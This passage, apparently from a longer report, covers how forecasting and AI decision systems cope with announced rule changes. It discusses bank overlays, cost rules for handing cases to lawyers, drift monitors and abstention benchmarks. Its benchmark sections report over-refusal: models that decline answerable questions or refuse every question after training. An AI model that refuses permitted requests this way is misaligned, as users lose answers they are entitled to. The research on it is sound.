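Planners can also add event variables to the model themselves. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) studied a British retailer where planners did this. Adding a variable takes less mental effort than adjusting each forecast, and one variable can serve many products. The planners could identify important events, but they did so inconsistently and added far too many variables, so the method worked less well than Sroginis had expected. A variable for an ordinary week lets the model fit random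 variation as if an event had caused it.

In a laboratory experiment, Sroginis had more success with decomposition, which splits the information about an event into parts that people judge separately. People made fewer and smaller adjustments, and their forecasts improved. The seller in the earlier example could ask separately how much of the tax will reach the price and how customers will respond, instead of asking directly for the new sales figure.

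A firm can also let its planners adjust forecasts as usual and correct the results afterwards. It estimates from past data how much of an adjustment usually proves right, with separate figures for upward and downward changes. If upward adjustments have on average been twice as large as needed, it halves the next one. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) proposes this kind of monitoring and correction, and a correction procedure improved accuracy in Fildes and colleagues' analysis of the 147,000 forecasts. This remedy has the best field evidence, and a firm could also apply it to a language model that revises baseline forecasts. However, it may stop working once planners know about it, because they may put in less effort or inflate their adjustments to offset the correction, as Trapero and colleagues point out. The correction is also based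 on past events, so it may shrink a justified adjustment for an event unlike any of them.

### Bank overlays

Banks make judgmental adjustments on a much larger scale. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank sets money aside for expected loan losses before borrowers default. Its models usually multiply the probability of default by the share of the loan that the bank would lose and by the amount owed. These models are estimated from past defaults, so they may miss a risk that those records do not contain. Banks can account for such a risk with an overlay, which is a manual addition to the model's result.

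Take a bank with €1,000 million in loans, of which €200 million went to exporters. If the model puts the probability of default at 2% and the loss on a defaulted loan at 40%, the bank sets aside €8 million. Then a government announces tariffs that will hurt the exporters. The bank could add a lump sum of, say, €2 million. Alternatively, it could make an in-model adjustment and raise the exporters' probability of default from 2% to 4%, which adds

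€200 million × 2% × 40% = €1.6 million

Both figures rest on judgment, since the past defaults do not show what these tariffs will do. With the in-model adjustment, the bank at least states the assumption behind the amount and ties it to particular loans, so somebody can later check whether 4% of the exporters defaulted. The consultancy d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) lists other in-model adjustments, such as adding an economic scenario with its own weight, or treating a whole group of loans as having become significantly riskier. A bank that uses several at once has to avoid double counting, because a scenario with high tariffs may already raise the exporters' probability of default.

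The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has reviewed these practices repeatedly. *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (McCaul and Walter, 2023), a post by two senior ECB supervisors, lists energy supply, geopolitical risks and inflation among the emerging risks that banks had to capture. The ECB sent individual banks its findings and said how it expected them to fix weaknesses and adopt better practices from their peers. It then examined the banks again for *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (ECB, 2024).

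According to Banco de España, the second review covered 53 banks and found that they had become better since 2023 at including new risks in their expected losses. But KPMG's (2024) summary of the same report says that many banks still set aside too little or nothing for these risks. The two accounts are compatible if banks improved from a low starting point.

A sales planner learns within weeks whether an adjustment was right, but loan losses may take years to appear. Supervisors therefore mainly judge whether a bank has identified a risk and has a reasonable method for it, so their findings of progress are not evidence that the amounts were accurate. Banks are also likely to err in the opposite direction from sales planners, who tend to raise forecasts because they fear running out of stock. Every euro a bank adds for expected losses reduces its reported profit, so it has a reason to identify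 too few events that call for an adjustment.

The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) makes follow-up work on earlier priorities a key focus, and d-fine interprets these priorities and the 2024 report together as forcing banks to act on new risks in their loss estimates. Meanwhile, according to Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks*, overlays shrank from 16% of the banks' loss allowances at the end of 2021 to 12% at the end of 2023 and 10% at the end of 2024. *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026) reports that overlays continued to decline on average in the 2025 accounts, even though banks remained concerned about American tariffs.

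A smaller share could mean that banks have moved new risks into their models, released money set aside for the pandemic, or become complacent. The totals do not show which of these happened. The trend may also have reversed, since the European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in June 2026 that some banks seemed to be raising overlays again. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) links this to geopolitical uncertainty but cautions that part of the increase may be seasonal.

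## When a system should abstain, hand over or fall back

If an operator cannot update a system before a rule changes, the system can at least avoid answering questions the change affects. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. A higher threshold normally raises precision and lowers coverage.

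Abstaining leaves open who decides the cases the model declines. Learning to defer is a method that compares the model with a person and gives each case to whichever has the lower expected loss. A system can also fall back on a simple fixed rule.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs a tenants' association 100, a lawyer's review costs 8, and lawyers err in 3% of cases. If p is the model's chance of error, the expected costs are

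answering = 100 · p

handing over = 8 + 0.03 × 100 = 11

The association should therefore hand a case over when p, the model's chance of error, exceeds 11%. At 5%, the model's answer costs 5 on average, so a review costing 11 would waste 6. At 20%, the answer costs 20 on average, so the review would save 9.

The threshold for handing over a case also depends on how often the reviewers err. Suppose a review costs 8 and a wrong answer costs 100. If lawyers err in 20% of disputes that involve several leases, handing one over costs 28 on average, so the model should do so only when its own chance of error exceeds 28%. A system can learn when to defer by estimating both error rates from past cases.

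### Confidence learned under the old rule

Operators usually take the cost rule's p from the model's stated confidence, after checking that confidence against past outcomes. Suppose the association's model called emailed objections invalid in 2024 with 98% confidence and was right 98% of the time. Assume that 95% of such emails are valid under the new version of section 574b and that the rest fail to name the sender. The model still calls them invalid with 98% confidence. The cost rule compares 2 with 11, so the model answers, although each answer now costs 95 on average.

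A model's confidence can be misleading even when only the inputs change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that as inputs moved further from the training data, abstention no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models for Earth observation by having them skip the 10% of cases they were least confident about. The resulting gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the shift grew, and the most overconfident models did worse with abstention than without it.

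### Detecting failures without outcomes

Some monitors try to detect a failing model before any outcomes arrive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, proposed one called D3M, which works like this:

1. It trains a model with a range of plausible weights in its last layer, so that it can draw many slightly different versions of the model.
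2. On samples of old data, it records the highest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the main model. Repeating this gives a normal range.
3. It calculates the same share for new cases and raises an alarm if the result is unusually high.

With 50 new cases, D3M detected the failure in 69% of tests on heart patients from other hospitals and 99% of tests on tissue images from another hospital. It also raised few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's performance had barely changed.

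The proof that D3M works assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. A regime change violates that assumption. All the versions of the association's model would have learned from cases under the old rule, so they would all classify the emailed objection as invalid, and D3M would detect nothing unusual.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this limit directly with a related monitor for TabPFN. They changed the correct answers in ten datasets but not the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the datasets the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value on the unchanged data. On the tenth it rose to 0.79, because the sampling had also slightly altered the inputs.

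*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this limit as mathematical, so a better monitor of this kind would not help. An operator needs either outcomes or another source of information about the change.

### Certifying answers after a shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how many outcomes an operator needs to certify a selective predictor. They test the predictor on fresh cases with known right answers. For a target precision of 90%, it passes if it makes so few errors that a predictor with a true error rate of 10% would do as well at most 5% of the time.

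Even a perfect predictor needs 29 answered cases to pass. A predictor with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 for an 80% chance of passing, and can make at most 11 errors among them. If the operator wants a separate certificate for each of 50 groups of cases, that predictor needs 450 answered cases per group. With a true error rate of 9%, which is close to the limit, it would need 13,407 per group.

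A certificate applies only to the conditions in which the operator collected the cases. Priye and colleagues tested how changed conditions affect models that sort users' requests by purpose. In one set of tests, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the known purposes. In another, they kept the requests the same and turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors, which is a change in P(y|x).

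| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no known purpose | None | 0.753 | – |
| 30% of requests fit no known purpose | Reweight old cases by the exact new shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests fit no known purpose | Reweight old cases by estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% shift in outcomes | Set new thresholds with fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
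| 10% shift in outcomes | Set new thresholds with fresh labels | No certificate | 0 |

When the mix of requests changed, reweighting restored precision but considerably reduced coverage. It cannot correct for a change in outcomes. Fresh labels restored precision after the 5% shift, but the models then answered only about half of the requests. After the 10% shift, even the most confident answers were wrong too often to meet a 90% precision target, so the system abstained on every request.

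The researchers also ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic and checked for problems at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it caught a 2.5% shift in outcomes only 11.3% of the time, so the system would usually have kept answering as before.

A 2.5% shift is small compared with a reform that reverses the answer in a fifth of cases. Such a reform would produce about 10 extra errors in 50 labelled cases, which a monitor should detect quickly once it has the labels. But labels often arrive late, after the wrong answers have reached users.

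### Triggers set by the calendar

An announced change lets an operator act before the first error. In *Available Guardrails*, the system had to abstain on everything after the 10% shift because nothing indicated which confident answers had become wrong. When the change comes from an Act, its text often identifies those answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee its accuracy under an arbitrary shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or can decline some cases. The text of a reform can justify such assumptions.

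The association could proceed as follows:

1. Once the reform is official, it describes the affected cases by type and as-of date. Here they are objections emailed on or after 1 January 2025.
2. It decides who or what will handle them, briefs the lawyers and tests the routing on invented cases.
3. Shortly before the effective date, it checks that parliament has not postponed the change.
4. From that date, it takes the affected cases away from the old model. An objection emailed in December stays with the old model, even if the question comes in January.
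5. It runs an updated model in the background and compares its answers with the reviewed outcomes. When the updated model has a good enough record, it takes over.

Raising the confidence threshold is the crudest option. The old model is 98% confident about emailed objections, so the association would have to set the threshold above 98% to catch them, which would also send most other cases to the lawyers. A higher threshold makes more sense when an operator knows the date of a change but not which cases it affects.

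Suppose the association receives 1,000 objections in January, of which 200 are emails, and the old model errs on 2% of the other 800. A simple rule that treats every email as valid would err on the 5% that fail to name the sender. The table shows the expected cost for the month, including the case in which parliament postpones the reform and the association doesn't notice:

| Response | Reform takes effect | Reform postponed |
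|---|---|---|
| Old model answers everything | 20,600 | 2,000 |
| Lawyers review everything | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Lawyers review the emails | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Simple rule decides the emails | 2,600 | 21,200 |

The simple rule costs the least if the reform takes effect and the most if it does not. Having lawyers review the emails is never the cheapest option, but it is never very expensive, provided the lawyers know which rule is in force. With these figures, review has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the reform takes effect on time is between about 10% and 94%. Section 574b was a good candidate for the simple rule once the gazette had published the Act. The high-risk duties in the AI Act were a better case for review, because lawmakers postponed them less than two months before they were due to apply.

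Review also produces labels. If lawyers check all 200 emails a month, the association can reach the 179 cases in the certification example within a month. If it labelled only 5% of the emails, it would get 10 labels a month and need a year and a half. A 90% precision target fits the costs here because it allows a 10% error rate, just under the 11% at which handing over becomes worthwhile.

None of the studies above tests a trigger that fires on a preset date, so the argument for one rests on these costs and on the weakness of the alternatives. Such a trigger also faces practical objections.

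The lawyers may not have time for 200 extra reviews. Rushed reviewers make more mistakes, but on these emails even lawyers who were wrong half the time would cost 58 per case, compared with 95 for the old model. If there are still too many cases, the assistant can tell tenants that the rule has changed and quote the new text without judging their objection. This is less helpful than a decision, but it avoids telling a tenant with a valid objection to give up.

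More seriously, the reviewers may know only the old rule. If the lawyers also reject emailed objections, each review costs 103, which is worse than letting the model answer. Their decisions would also agree with the old model's, so the association could collect 179 reviewed cases and certify a model that is wrong about almost all of those cases. The association should therefore give reviewers the new text and have someone who has read the Act check a sample of their decisions.

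Briefing reviewers works less well when the announcement does not contain the answer. Like the model, a planner who reviews a sales forecast before a new tax takes effect has no past cases to learn from, and people's adjustments to forecasts have a mixed record. Handing over to the planner then mainly lets the firm make a cautious decision, such as placing a smaller first order.

Postponement matters less if the trigger depends on the status of the change as well as its date. An operator can store the trigger as "1 January 2025, if in force" and require a person to confirm the status. The plans could still change at the last minute, after that check.

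### Whether language models abstain by themselves

A language model would need less outside control if it declined questions whose answers might have changed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline. One dataset, FreshQA, contains questions about changing facts. The researchers counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the models. They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or added a caveat.

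On FreshQA, the models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have. Across the whole benchmark, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

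When the models abstained, they were usually right to, so false refusals were less of a problem. A system prompt that described when to abstain made them abstain more often without causing many more false refusals. The models date from early 2025 or before. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Other tests found more false refusals. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world events, reports that most models refused more questions about 2023 to 2025, the period in which their training data ended. One model, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often on events before its cutoff. In the German statute benchmark, by contrast, ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the post-cutoff questions when it answered from memory.

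Newer models still often act when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave agents pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. On average, the agents handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. No model got both tasks right in more than 60% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. These tasks cover many reasons to stop, so they are only indirect evidence about outdated knowledge.

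Training a model to abstain can easily make it abstain too often. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on questions about facts that change over time, some of which could not be answered from the supplied text. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model trained by reinforcement learning largely ignored the option to abstain. When they raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

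The results did not carry over well to other subjects either. On a general reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly declined 1,266 before reinforcement learning but also refused 1,047 questions that had answers. After reinforcement learning on the easier set of time questions, it almost stopped refusing altogether, correctly declining 11 questions and wrongly refusing 4.

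If a model can search, searching is better than refusing. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 questions drawn from news after their cutoffs, though older knowledge was enough to answer some of them. Cues in the questions partly determined whether the models searched. This is a weakness for foreseeable changes because a tenant who asks whether an emailed objection is valid, for example, gives no hint that the law has changed.

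An operator can supply the hint by naming the affected cases and the effective date in the system prompt. Adding a date can cause false refusals, but apparently only if the date is implausible. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for dates that would disrupt models' answers to questions that don't depend on the date. For two Llama models, dates far from the present lowered accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points, mostly by triggering refusals. Dates between 2024 and 2026 caused no statistically significant loss.

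Changing the date line from one plausible date to another still switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. An operator who compares results before and after adding a notice should therefore keep the date line fixed, or the comparison will mix the effect of the notice with the effect of the date.

### Intervals that widen after errors

A numerical forecasting model can show uncertainty by giving a wider interval. For a 90% interval, conformal prediction extends the forecast on each side by a margin that about 90% of past errors stayed within. After a jump in the quantity being forecast, the past errors are smaller than the new ones, so the interval is too narrow.

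Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, also adjusts the percentage. After each outcome it applies the update

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

where α is the target share of misses, α_t is the share the forecaster currently aims for, and miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls the speed. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly.

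Take the seller whose sales fall from about 100 to 88 because of a tax, ignoring early buying. The forecaster has 60 past errors, none larger than 6, and keeps forecasting 100. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers α_t by 0.018:

| Month | α_t | Interval | Sales of about 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.100 | Within 6 of 100 | Missed |
| February | 0.082 | Within 6 of 100 | Missed |
| March | 0.064 | Within 6 of 100 | Missed |
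| April | 0.046 | About 12 either side of 100 | At the lower edge |

By April, the three new errors, each about 12, make up more than 4.6% of the record, so the margin has to cover errors of that size. With α_t fixed at 0.1, the interval would not widen until July. Adaptation therefore cuts the lag from six missed months to three. It would take longer for forecasts made three months ahead, because each outcome arrives later.

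A larger step adjusts the interval faster but more erratically. With γ = 0.1, one miss lowers α_t to 0.01. The forecaster then needs at least 99 past errors to set a limit but has only 61, so the interval for February has no limits.

The method guarantees that the average share of misses approaches α in the long run, however the data change. With γ = 0.02 and α_t starting at 0.1, the average differs from α by at most 46/T after T periods. This bound is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 periods but 77 after 60 months, which is too loose to be useful to the seller.

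Because of the announcement, the seller can change the interval for January in December. If the estimated effect of the tax has a standard error of 3 and monthly sales have a standard deviation of 2, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 4), or 3.6. A 90% interval around 88 then runs from about 82 to 94. The adaptive update can start from this interval and correct its width if the standard error turns out to be too small.
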